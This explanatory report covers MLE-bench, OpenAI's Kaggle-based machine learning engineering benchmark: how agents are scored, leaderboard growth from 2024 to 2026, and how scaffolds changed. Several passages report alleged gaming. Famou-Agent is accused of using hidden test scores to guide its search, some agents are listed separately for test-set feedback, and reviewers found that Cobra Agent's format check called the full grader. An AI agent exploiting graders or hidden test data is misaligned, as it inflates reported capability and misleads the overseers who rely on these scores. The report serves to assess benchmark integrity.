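# Score growth on machine learning research benchmarks after a model's release, and what caused it

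## How MLE-bench turns a model into a score

MLE-bench tests AI systems on machine learning engineering, the work of preparing data, training predictive systems on it and finding out why they perform badly. A team at OpenAI released it in October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisations post a dataset with a prediction problem and people compete for the best score. Researchers use it to compare AI systems with the people who entered those competitions, and its main score is the percentage of attempts that would have earned a Kaggle medal. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported 16.9% for its best system, which ran on OpenAI's language model o1-preview with a 24-hour limit. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) reported 70.7% with the same limit and 76.0% with 48 hours.

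Newer language models explain only part of that rise, because scores also went up for unchanged models. In May 2025, seven months after the first result, Yang, Yang and colleagues (*R&D-Agent*, 2025) obtained 22.4% with the same o1-preview model, using a new program they had written to run it.

The official *MLE-Bench* leaderboard lists the two results as 17.12% ± 0.61 and 22.40% ± 0.50, where the figure after ± is the standard error over repeated runs. The gap is several times larger than the noise between runs. It amounts to an increase from about 12.9 medals to about 16.8 across 75 competitions. Nearly three of the four extra medals came from the 22 least complex competitions and one from the 15 most complex, while the medal count in the other 38 hardly changed.

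Besides a different program, Yang and colleagues used a machine with a third of the processor cores, half the memory and another type of graphics processor (GPU). Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison on equal hardware because OpenAI removed o1-preview from its programming interface on 28 July 2025, according to its *Deprecations* page.

### One attempt from start to finish

In one of the 75 competitions, the task is to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Chemists can calculate it from quantum mechanics, but this takes days or weeks per molecule, so in 2019 a group of British universities offered prizes on Kaggle for a fast approximation.

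An attempt on it begins with a folder of files. One file describes the competition and gives the scoring formula. The others contain the data: a table of atom pairs with their known interaction strengths, a second table of atom pairs without them, and the three-dimensional structure of each molecule. Under the general instructions, the AI system must train a predictor on the first table, apply it to the second and save the predictions as a CSV file, a plain-text table. The system may not write predictions directly from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions.

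In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the system then had up to 24 hours on a standard machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU. It worked without human help, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. At any time it could send its CSV file to a program that checks whether the format is valid but gives no score. Kaggle's human entrants often had more feedback, since many competitions allow up to five submissions a day and return a score for each. An AI system on MLE-bench has to estimate its own progress, usually by holding back some of the training data and testing on that.

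MLE-bench grades submissions against answers that the system has not seen. Kaggle often keeps its original test answers secret even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from the public training data, by default using a tenth of it. They checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the new test set as on the old one. Some of the new test sets are tiny. The competition on reading burnt papyrus scrolls has one test sample, and one on finding structures in kidney tissue has three.

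The grading code computes the score with the competition's own formula and finds where that score would have placed on the final human leaderboard. That place determines the medal. The medal cut-offs, which Chan and colleagues took from Kaggle, depend on how many teams took part.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
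| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, an entry must finish in the top 200 for bronze and the top 14 for gold. With 50 teams, 20th place is enough for bronze. Kaggle intends these cut-offs to reflect a similar achievement at every competition size, but the share of teams an entry must beat for bronze still ranges from 60% to 90%, depending on the number of teams.

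### Model, scaffold, agent and run budget

The 16.9% result came from attempts like this one, made with o1-preview and a program called AIDE. The *model* is o1-preview, the trained language model that writes the text and code. AIDE is the *scaffold*, which sends prompts to the model, runs the code it returns, stores the results and decides which earlier solution to improve next. A model and its scaffold together form an *agent*. MLE-bench scores agents because a model alone cannot open a file or run a training script. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, likewise describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

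An agent can contain more than one model. In all the AIDE runs of October 2024, GPT-4o read each script's output and gave feedback on it, whichever model had written the code. Chan and colleagues expected this to matter little, since the feedback step mostly concerns format. Still, the 17% agent was o1-preview with some help from GPT-4o, whereas Yang and colleagues used o1-preview for both roles in their scaffold.

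The *run budget* limits the hours, hardware and model calls an agent can use on one task. For o1-preview in AIDE, it was 24 hours on the machine described above and at most 500 candidate solutions. One pass through all 75 competitions at that budget takes up to 1,800 GPU hours. In an average pass, o1-preview processed 127.5 million input tokens (word fragments) and generated 15 million.

The *MLE-Bench* page recommends the same run time and machine for every submission, but only asks teams to report any departures. Many teams do use a different setup, and the published results that Chen and colleagues collected range from 12 hours on one older V100 GPU to 24 hours on two H100s. *Praxist* (2026), a paper on another agent, therefore keeps its MLE-bench results separate from the public leaderboard and compares only agents run on the same pool of hardware.

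### From medals to a medal rate

The main score, the *medal rate*, is the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. With the recommended minimum of three runs per competition, there are 225 attempts, so each medal adds 0.44 percentage points. An attempt that ends without a valid file counts as a failure and stays in the denominator. A rate of 100% would be extraordinary by human standards, since Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

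The 75 tasks are a selection from 5,673 finished competitions. Chan and colleagues excluded those that Kaggle's users had organised themselves, which left 586, and engineers then screened these by hand for relevance to present-day work and for whether the grading could be reproduced. They also sorted the chosen tasks by the time an experienced engineer would need for a sensible solution, leaving out the time a computer spends on training:

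- Low complexity, under 2 hours: 22 tasks, which also form a cheaper version called MLE-bench Lite
- Medium, 2 to 10 hours: 38 tasks
- High, over 10 hours: 15 tasks

These labels describe human working time, which is different from the difficulty of winning a medal. o1-preview in AIDE won medals on 34.3% of its attempts at Low tasks, 8.8% at Medium and 10.0% at High. The rate was slightly higher on High tasks than on Medium ones, but the difference is within the margin of error. The Low group makes up 29% of the 75 tasks but supplied about 60% of that agent's medals, so the overall medal rate is sensitive to results on that group.

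A medal is also all or nothing. An agent that climbs from the bottom of a leaderboard to just below the bronze line earns no medal, but a slight improvement from there earns a full one. According to the *MLE-Bench* page, the best human score and the median score are almost the same on three of the Low tasks, so a very small improvement can move a submission past hundreds of teams.

*MLE-World* (2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. On 17 competitions, AIDE won gold twice as often as a rival method called Fusion (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%). Yet Fusion produced valid submissions more often, and the average share of human competitors it beat was 10.4 percentage points higher. No method won a medal in nine of the 17 competitions, and one competition with a small leaderboard supplied more than half of all the golds. The bronze cut-off is less extreme than the gold one used in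 that study, but it can distort results in the same way. A difference of a few points in medal rate between two agents may come from a handful of competitions where both score close to the cut-off.

### The comparisons of October 2024

For the first paper, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds, then tested four models in the scaffold that had done best. The last column of the table is the medal rate divided by the rate of valid submissions.

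| Scaffold | Model | Valid submissions | Better than the median human entry | Medal rate | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% ± 1.1 | 20% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% ± 0.5 | 16% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% ± 1.8 | 15% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% ± 1.0 | 11% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% ± 1.4 | 8% |
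| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% ± 0.5 | 2% |

The MLAB figure is based on about two medals in 225 attempts, and the leaderboard now lists it as 1.6%. The three scaffolds rank in the same order in both places.

Moving GPT-4o from OpenHands to AIDE doubled its medal rate, and replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE doubled the rate again. The first doubling came from better submissions, since GPT-4o produced valid ones about equally often in OpenHands and AIDE. The second owed more to an increase in valid submissions, which rose by half, than to medals per valid submission, which rose by rather less.

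The differences between the scaffolds were fairly mundane. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose programs that give the model a set of tools and let it decide when it has finished. With these scaffolds, GPT-4o often stopped early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although it was instructed to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, keeps asking the model for a better solution until time runs out or it reaches 500 candidates. In MLAB, the model also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

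Chan and colleagues repaired the most obvious faults in the scaffolds before taking these measurements. They reworded the description of MLAB's "final answer" tool to discourage early endings and cut off its longest file listings. In AIDE they changed the rule for choosing the best solution, so that a script without a valid output file could no longer be chosen. OpenHands ran with 100 GiB of memory, less than a quarter of what the machine had. The scores of 0.8%, 4.4% and 8.7% therefore come from scaffolds moderately repaired by people who had not written them, and more work would probably have changed all three scores. None of the scaffolds got the model to plan for its resources. Agents ran commands that overloaded the memory or the disk, which killed the run, and they rarely considered how long their code would take.

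The experiments also left half of the combinations of model and scaffold untested. Only GPT-4o ran in all three scaffolds, and o1-preview did not run in OpenHands or MLAB. The October 2024 results therefore don't show whether a stronger model would have kept working without a program to push it, which would have shrunk AIDE's advantage, or would have made better use of AIDE than GPT-4o did.

### Why OpenAI built it, and what it leaves out

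Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench to give early warning of AI systems that can speed up AI research. In their ethics statement, they worried that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone can work out the consequences. They proposed the benchmark as a measure for the safety policies under which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities. They wrote that a model that solves a large fraction of the benchmark can probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks.

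That sentence is about a model, but the scores are for agents. If a developer tests a new model in a weak scaffold and finds a low medal rate, the low rate may be due more to the scaffold than to the model.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean and documented data, and a number to optimise, while research at an AI company often has none of these and includes working out what to measure. A high medal rate is thus evidence of some of the skills that AI research needs, such as handling large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging, but it is little evidence that a model can choose a problem worth solving.

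The comparison with humans is also inexact. The test sets differ from those used in the original competitions, and an agent working today on a competition from 2015 can use better methods developed in the ten years since. Because the competitions are public, a model's training data may also include the winning solutions, although the paper's tests on GPT-4o found no sign that this had raised its scores.

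In a 2025 conference talk, Chan and colleagues called scaffolds "still immature" and said it is easy to underestimate what a model can do. They said that agents do not simply work when first run, and that testers have to revisit the scaffold, the instructions and the environment repeatedly.

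## Scores reached with already released models, 2024 to 2026

The official MLE-bench leaderboard contains 28 results. OpenAI measured six for the October 2024 paper, and other teams submitted the remaining 22 between May 2025 and March 2026. Over that time the best score rose from 17.12% to 64.44%. Several models appear more than once, so the leaderboard also shows how far scores rose with models already public.

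### The leaderboard in order of date

*ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reprints all 28 results. The table below lists OpenAI's best result and the 22 that followed it. Scores in bold were the highest on the leaderboard as of their date.

| Date | Agent | Team | Model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2024 | AIDE | OpenAI | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | **17.12** |
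| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | Microsoft | o1-preview | 24 | 48.2 | 9.0 | 18.7 | **22.40** |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | Meta | o3 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | **31.60** |
| 17 Jun 2025 | ML-Master | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48.5 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 29.33 |
| 28 Jul 2025 | Neo | Neo | undisclosed | 36 | 48.5 | 29.8 | 24.4 | **34.22** |
| 15 Aug 2025 | R&D-Agent | Microsoft | o3, GPT-4.1 | 24 | 51.5 | 19.3 | 26.7 | 30.22 |
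| 12 Sep 2025 | InternAgent | Shanghai AI Laboratory | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 62.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | **36.44** |
| 26 Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | Microsoft | GPT-5 | 12 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.11 |
| 6 Oct 2025 | Operand ensemble | Operand | GPT-5 | 24 | 63.6 | 33.3 | 20.0 | **39.56** |
| 10 Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Baidu | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | **43.56** |
| 3 Nov 2025 | MLE-STAR-Pro 1.0 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 66.7 | 25.4 | 31.1 | 38.67 |
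| 10 Nov 2025 | Thesis | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 65.2 | 45.6 | 31.1 | **48.44** |
| 25 Nov 2025 | MLE-STAR-Pro 1.5 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 68.2 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 44.00 |
| 7 Dec 2025 | Leeroo | Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 68.2 | 44.7 | 40.0 | **50.67** |
| 16 Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | **56.44** |
| 27 Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Baidu | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | **59.56** |
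| 5 Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Fractal | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 74.2 | 45.6 | 35.6 | 52.00 |
| 5 Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Fractal | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | **61.33** |
| 25 Jan 2026 | MARS | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 74.2 | 52.6 | 37.8 | 56.00 |
| 14 Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.33 |
| 17 Feb 2026 | MARS+ | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 78.8 | 60.5 | 44.4 | **62.67** |
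| 23 Feb 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Baidu | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 42.2 | **64.44** |
| 6 Mar 2026 | AIBuildAI | UC San Diego | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 46.7 | 63.11 |

Established companies submitted 13 of the 22 later results. Universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute, submitted five, and the start-ups Neo, Operand, Thesis and Leeroo submitted one each. Only Google's four results are known to come from the company that trained the model.

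The record rose by 19 points in the eleven months to mid-September 2025, and by 28 in the next five months. New records did not always come from new models. At the end of December 2025, the leading agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public for nine months. It scored nine points higher than the only entry then using Gemini 3 Pro.

The dates are approximate. An earlier copy of the leaderboard dated AIRA-dojo's result to 2 November 2025 and a later copy dated it to 15 May, so the date column may mix experiment dates with submission dates.

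### Growth with the same model

Five models have both a first entry and a higher later one. The next table compares the two.

| Model | Public since | Months to first entry | First entry | Highest later entry | Gain in points | Months between entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 0.9 | 17.12 ± 0.61 (AIDE) | 22.40 ± 0.50 (R&D-Agent) | 5.28 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.9 | 29.33 ± 0.77 (ML-Master) | 36.44 ± 1.18 (InternAgent) | 7.11 | 2.9 |
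| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 6.5 | 43.56 ± 0.89 (Famou-Agent) | 59.56 ± 0.89 (Famou-Agent 2.0) | 16.00 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 1.6 | 35.11 ± 0.44 (R&D-Agent) | 39.56 ± 0.44 (Operand) | 4.45 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 0.6 | 50.67 ± 1.33 (Leeroo) | 64.44 ± 1.18 (Famou-Agent 2.0) | 13.77 | 2.6 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the release date is that of the first preliminary version open to the public.

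Every gain is at least five times the standard error of the difference, so lucky runs are unlikely to explain them. The largest gain, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, amounts to 12 more medals in 75 competitions. The model's own developer did not produce the higher score in any of the five rows.

The table doesn't show what caused the growth, because teams changed the scaffold between the first entry and the later one, and often the time allowed and the hardware too. With GPT-5, R&D-Agent had 12 hours per competition and Operand's agent had 24. Operand's agent also made light use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the two entries didn't use quite the same model.

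A model's first public entry may also differ from what the model could have scored at launch. The first entry with Gemini 2.5 Pro came more than six months after its release, when Baidu could build on a year of other teams' work on MLE-bench. An agent built in March 2025 might well have scored lower than 43.56%, in which case the growth since launch is larger than 16 points. The first entry with Gemini 3 Pro came only 19 days after release, but it used one team's scaffold, and a better scaffold might have produced a higher score on the same day.

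A model's best score also depends on how many entries use it. The leaderboard has two entries each for o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, four for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for Gemini 3 Pro. The best of seven will usually beat the best of two, even if no team learns anything from the others. Later entries often scored lower. Google's MLE-STAR-Pro, for example, reached 38.67% with Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after Baidu reached 43.56% with the same model, though it took half the time.

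Baidu's Famou-Agent has the higher score in both Gemini rows. Critics say its published code used hidden test scores to guide its search, which the team denies. Without Famou-Agent, the gain for Gemini 3 Pro would fall from 13.77 points to 12.0, the difference between Leeroo and MARS+. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from 16 points to 5.3, the difference between Google's two entries, the second of which had twice as many hours.

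### Low, Medium and High tasks

Between October 2024 and February 2026, the leading agent's medal rate rose from 35.9% to 80.3% on Low tasks, from 8.5% to 64.0% on Medium tasks and from 11.7% to 42.2% on High tasks. The leading agent thus won about 10 more medals on Low tasks, 21 more on Medium and between 4 and 5 more on High per pass through the benchmark, so most of the additional medals came from Medium tasks.

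The same calculation for each of the five models gives a different picture of the High tasks.

| Model | Extra medals on Low (22 tasks) | Medium (38) | High (15) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | 4.7 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 10.3 |

Later agents that kept the same model gained at most about one medal on High tasks, and sometimes none. So most of the rise from 12% to above 40% came when teams switched models. Newer models may have been necessary for these tasks, but their first entries also used newer scaffolds, and the leaderboard doesn't separate the two effects. Three runs on 15 tasks also make only 45 attempts, so the difference between 40.0% and 42.2% is one medal.

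Progress on High tasks slowed after December 2025, when ML-Master 2.0 reached 42.2%. The best leaderboard result since then is 46.7%, which is two more medals in 45 attempts. On Low tasks, three agents are tied at 80.3%, or 53 medals in 66 attempts.

### How an entry is submitted and checked

A team runs its agent and uses OpenAI's program to grade the output on the team's own machines. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the benchmark's files on GitHub. The request adds a row to the leaderboard and includes the grading reports. An OpenAI employee decides whether to accept it.

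A typical request, *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026), presented three runs of LoongFlow, another Baidu agent, which scored 62.66% with Gemini 3 Flash. The team counted missing attempts as failures and published the code the agent wrote for each competition in which it won a medal. Two readers asked for clearer rules on openness and on the use of test scores. The OpenAI maintainer replied that entries did not have to include source code or full details of the method, and accepted this one on 20 February 2026.

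OpenAI later moved LoongFlow to a separate list for agents that had used test-set feedback. That list also includes Disarray, an agent that uses four models from three companies. Disarray averaged 77.78% over three runs from February 2026, higher than any score on the main leaderboard.

Volunteers do much of the checking. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted three runs of the company Dalpha's Cobra Agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One reader said the submission would have been the top result.

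Another reader looked up Cobra Agent's scores on AI4Code, a competition to restore the order of cells in a programming notebook. It had scored between 0.855 and 0.861, just above the bronze threshold of 0.853, while no other agent had scored above 0.836. After more questions, Dalpha published code from five competitions, saying that it came from one of the three submitted runs and that the models varied between runs. A reader then found that the agent's format check called the full grading program. Dalpha answered that the agent received only whether a file was valid. Another reader noticed that the AI4Code training code used a different language model from the one Dalpha had named. The thread contains no answer from Dalpha on this.

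None of this shows that Cobra Agent broke a rule, but grading reports and a sample of code were not enough for the readers to tell whether it did. Other entries joined the leaderboard with less scrutiny.

### The state of the leaderboard in late 2026

OpenAI paused submissions in April 2026. In a request the following month, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) cited the 24 April announcement, offered to wait for the new process, and declared that the scaffold gives the agent no information from the hidden test data. Dalpha's request also remained open, pending new criteria.

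The public ranking has stopped changing because of the pause. The copy in *ScienceFlow*, from August 2026, still lists Famou-Agent 2.0 first with 64.44%, and its most recent result is AIBuildAI's from 6 March.

OpenAI had also announced a version 2 of MLE-bench, which would repair known faults in the tasks and mark each result with its version. The list of affected competitions grew from eight in late 2025 to eleven in early 2026. Version 2 had still not appeared in published comparisons by November 2026, when Chen and colleagues used the original 75 tasks. Some teams repair tasks themselves. The ScienceFlow team corrected the data for a speech recognition task, which can change ScienceFlow's overall score by at most 1.3 points relative to agents that used the faulty version.

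### Results published outside the leaderboard

Since the pause, new results on all 75 tasks have appeared only in papers. The table combines the ScienceFlow team's comparisons with those of Chen and colleagues.

| Date | Agent | Model | Hours | Runs | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | not listed | 70.7 |
| Jun 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | mean of 3 | 65.3 ± 0.8 |
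| Aug 2026 | Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | mean of 3 | 64.9 ± 0.4 |
| Aug 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | mean of 3 | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 1 | 70.7 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 1 | 76.0 |

*Praxist*, from August 2026, also covers all 75 tasks, with a single run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Only Iris beat a main leaderboard score using the same model. AIBuildAI had reached 63.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Five months later, Iris scored 1.8 points higher with that model, although it used half as much time. Scores grew far more with either Gemini model.

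ScienceFlow won 54, 53 and 51 medals in its three runs. Across all three, it won medals in 54 different competitions, so the other two runs added none that the best run had missed. Keeping the best attempt at each competition would raise the score only from 70.2%, the average of the three runs, to 72.0%. ScienceFlow won no medal in the other 21 competitions in any run.

Almost all of ScienceFlow's gain over the leaderboard came from Medium tasks, where it scored 74.6% against 64.0% for Famou-Agent 2.0. Both scored 80.3% on Low tasks, and ScienceFlow won one more medal in 45 attempts on High tasks. The paper reports a lead of 4.92 points over the best previous result, but that comparison omits AIBuildAI-2, which had reported 70.7% three months earlier.

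Model calls cost only about $8 per run in total across the 22 Low tasks, excluding GPU costs and counting calls on each task until the first medal, or to the end if there was none. ScienceFlow could use two GPUs per task, and its makers estimate that with one GPU the medal rate would have been 63.6%, about level with the official leader. The result also depended on running time, as the team's logs show medals in only 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours.

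Pro² Agent has the highest score of any agent that did not use test-set feedback, but Chen and colleagues ran it only once at each time limit. It won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48 hours. ScienceFlow's runs differed by up to three medals under identical conditions, so part of that four-medal gain could be due to chance. Pro² Agent also won gold less often than some earlier agents. Even with 48 hours, it won gold in 25.3% of competitions, while MARS+ won gold in 33.8% in February with 24 hours.

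Other recent results cover only MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 Low tasks. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that an agent called AiScientist scored 81.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and the same with GLM-5. Each score is the mean of three runs, so its lead over the leaderboard's 80.3% is one medal in 66 attempts.

The 90.9% score that warlockee submitted for Orze, an agent using Claude Opus 4 and Moonshot v1, comes from a single run on a set of tasks slightly different from the official one. The submission replaces the taxi fare competition, where the grader gave no medal, with the Spaceship Titanic competition, where Orze won gold. On the official 22 tasks, the same run would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

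Three agents on the official leaderboard had already scored 80.3% on Lite when Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed EvoMaster as the leader with 75.8% around May 2026. Wizwand's listing does not give EvoMaster's model or number of runs.

Meta tested AIRA₂, the successor to AIRA-dojo, with Gemini 3.1 on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions. *AIRA_2* (2026), first published in March, reports a mean percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, which is roughly the average share of human competitors that the agent beat. These figures can't be ranked against medal rates, because an agent can beat four-fifths of the field and still miss a medal in any competition with more than 500 teams.

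## What later agents do that the first ones did not

AIDE, the scaffold behind OpenAI's first MLE-bench results, has a model write a program, tests it, and then has the model revise the best version so far. According to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), later scaffolds mostly kept this plan. They differ from AIDE in how they pick the next program to revise, what they show the model about earlier attempts, how much of the program the model rewrites at once, and how they divide up the work and the time.

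Some teams measured the effect of a change with an ablation, which removes one part of an agent and keeps the model, running time and hardware the same. Others only compared a finished agent with an older one, which mixes the effects of every difference between the two.

### AIDE's loop, step by step

The company Weco AI released AIDE in April 2024, and Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, later set out the algorithm. It treats a competition as a search for the Python script *s* with the highest score *h(s)*. The score comes from validation data, a part of the training data that the script holds back for testing. A run goes like this:

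1. AIDE sends the model the task description and a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names. The model drafts a brief plan and a complete script.
2. AIDE runs the script, which trains a predictor, tests it on the validation data, prints the score and writes a file of predictions for the test set.
3. AIDE stores the script as a node in a tree, together with its score or error message.
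4. A fixed rule chooses what to do next. AIDE asks for new drafts until it has a set number of them. After that it goes back to a script that crashed, unless the model has already made too many repairs in a row. If there is nothing to repair, it takes the working script with the best score.
5. To debug a crashed script, the model gets the code and the error message and must keep the original approach. To improve a working script, it makes exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that the next score shows the effect of that change. The new script joins the tree as a child of the old one.
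6. When the time is up, AIDE submits the predictions of the script with the highest validation score.

Prompts for new drafts and improvements also include a summary of earlier attempts and their scores, which is shorter than the full history. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) examines AIDE runs of only 30 scripts each, while OpenAI allowed up to 500.

AIDE's loop has several weaknesses. It mostly refines one leading script, even if another approach would do better after more work. The model can't learn anything about the data beyond the preview until it has written a whole script. And each script calculates its own validation score, so a bug in the scoring code can put a bad script at the top.

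### Search rules and editing operators

In AIDE, the search rule decides which script to work on next, and the operators (draft, debug and improve) are the prompts that turn an old script into a new one. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues built the AIRA-dojo framework to vary the two separately (*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, 2025). They ran most comparisons on the 22 Low tasks, using DeepSeek-R1 with 24 hours and one H200 GPU.

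AIDE's search rule is greedy, meaning that it always improves the script with the best score. Toledo and colleagues tried two alternatives. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to weaker branches of the tree. At each fork it calculates a value for every branch and follows the highest:

value = average score of the branch + *c* × √(log(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The second term is large for branches the agent has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets its weight. Evolutionary search keeps a group of scripts, modifies or combines some of them, favoring high scorers, and drops the weakest.

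Neither alternative helped as long as the agent used AIDE's operators. Setting *c* to 0, 0.25 or 0.75 hardly changed the medal rate.

Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. The new prompts call for simple ideas first and more complex ones once a script has several children. When the model drafts or improves a script, its prompt includes only the attempts that started from the same script, and when it debugs, its prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs. The prompts also encourage the model to reason at length before it answers. With greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, just over one extra medal per pass through the 22 tasks. With tree search and the new operators, the rate reached 47%, another third of a medal per pass.

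The model, hours and GPU were the same in this comparison, but the new prompts roughly doubled the amount of text the model generated, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

Moving AIDE into AIRA-dojo had a larger effect than the new operators. With o1-preview, AIDE's medal rate on the Low tasks rose from 35.2% in OpenAI's runs to 45.9% in AIRA-dojo. The AIRA-dojo runs also used an H200 GPU, which is much faster than the A10 OpenAI used, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the software alone.

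Later experiments differ on how much the search rule matters. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with eight GPUs and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 competitions. After 24 hours, its average percentile rank was 71.8% with evolutionary search and 64.0% when every attempt started from scratch. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four rules using GLM 5.2 on a single GPU, and the largest difference was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. One possible reason is that eight GPUs produce many more scripts in a day, so a good rule has more of them to choose from.

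### Picking the final submission by a noisy score

AIDE and most of its successors submit the script with the highest validation score. Validation data are only a sample, so every score is a little too high or too low, and the highest score is often too high by chance.

Suppose a bronze medal requires 85.5% accuracy on the test set and an agent has three scripts. With about 1,200 validation examples, a measured accuracy is typically off by about one percentage point.

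| Script | Accuracy on the test set | Error in validation | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | −0.4 | 85.6% |
| B | 85.0% | +0.3 | 85.3% |
| C | 85.0% | +1.1 | 86.1% |

The agent submits C and wins nothing, although script A would have earned bronze.

The risk grows with the number of scripts that are nearly as good as the best one. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, A scores highest 76% of the time against one rival like B, 34% of the time against nine, and 18% of the time against 29. A longer search can therefore lower the final score if it adds many mediocre scripts and few better ones.

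To measure the loss on real tasks, Toledo and colleagues let their agents search as usual, then picked the final script by its hidden test score, which competing agents are not allowed to do. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. For tree search and evolutionary search, this gained as much as using test scores throughout the run. For the greedy agents, it gained more than 60% as much. Most of the loss therefore came from the final choice, when the agent passed over a better script it already had.

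In runs of 90 hours, validation scores kept rising while medal rates eventually fell. The tree-search agent's medal rate declined after about 50 hours. The rate for the greedy agent with the new operators rose to about 53% before it also declined. Toledo and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which the search adapts scripts to the particular validation examples and makes them worse on new data.

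Several of the same researchers later tested that explanation and mostly rejected it. In AIDE-style agents, each script can split the data differently and use its own scoring code, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw scoring bugs that produced perfect results regardless of how the data was split. The AIRA₂ agent therefore trains on a fixed 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scores every script on another 10% to guide the search and on the last 10% to choose the submission. The agent never sees the labels for either 10%.

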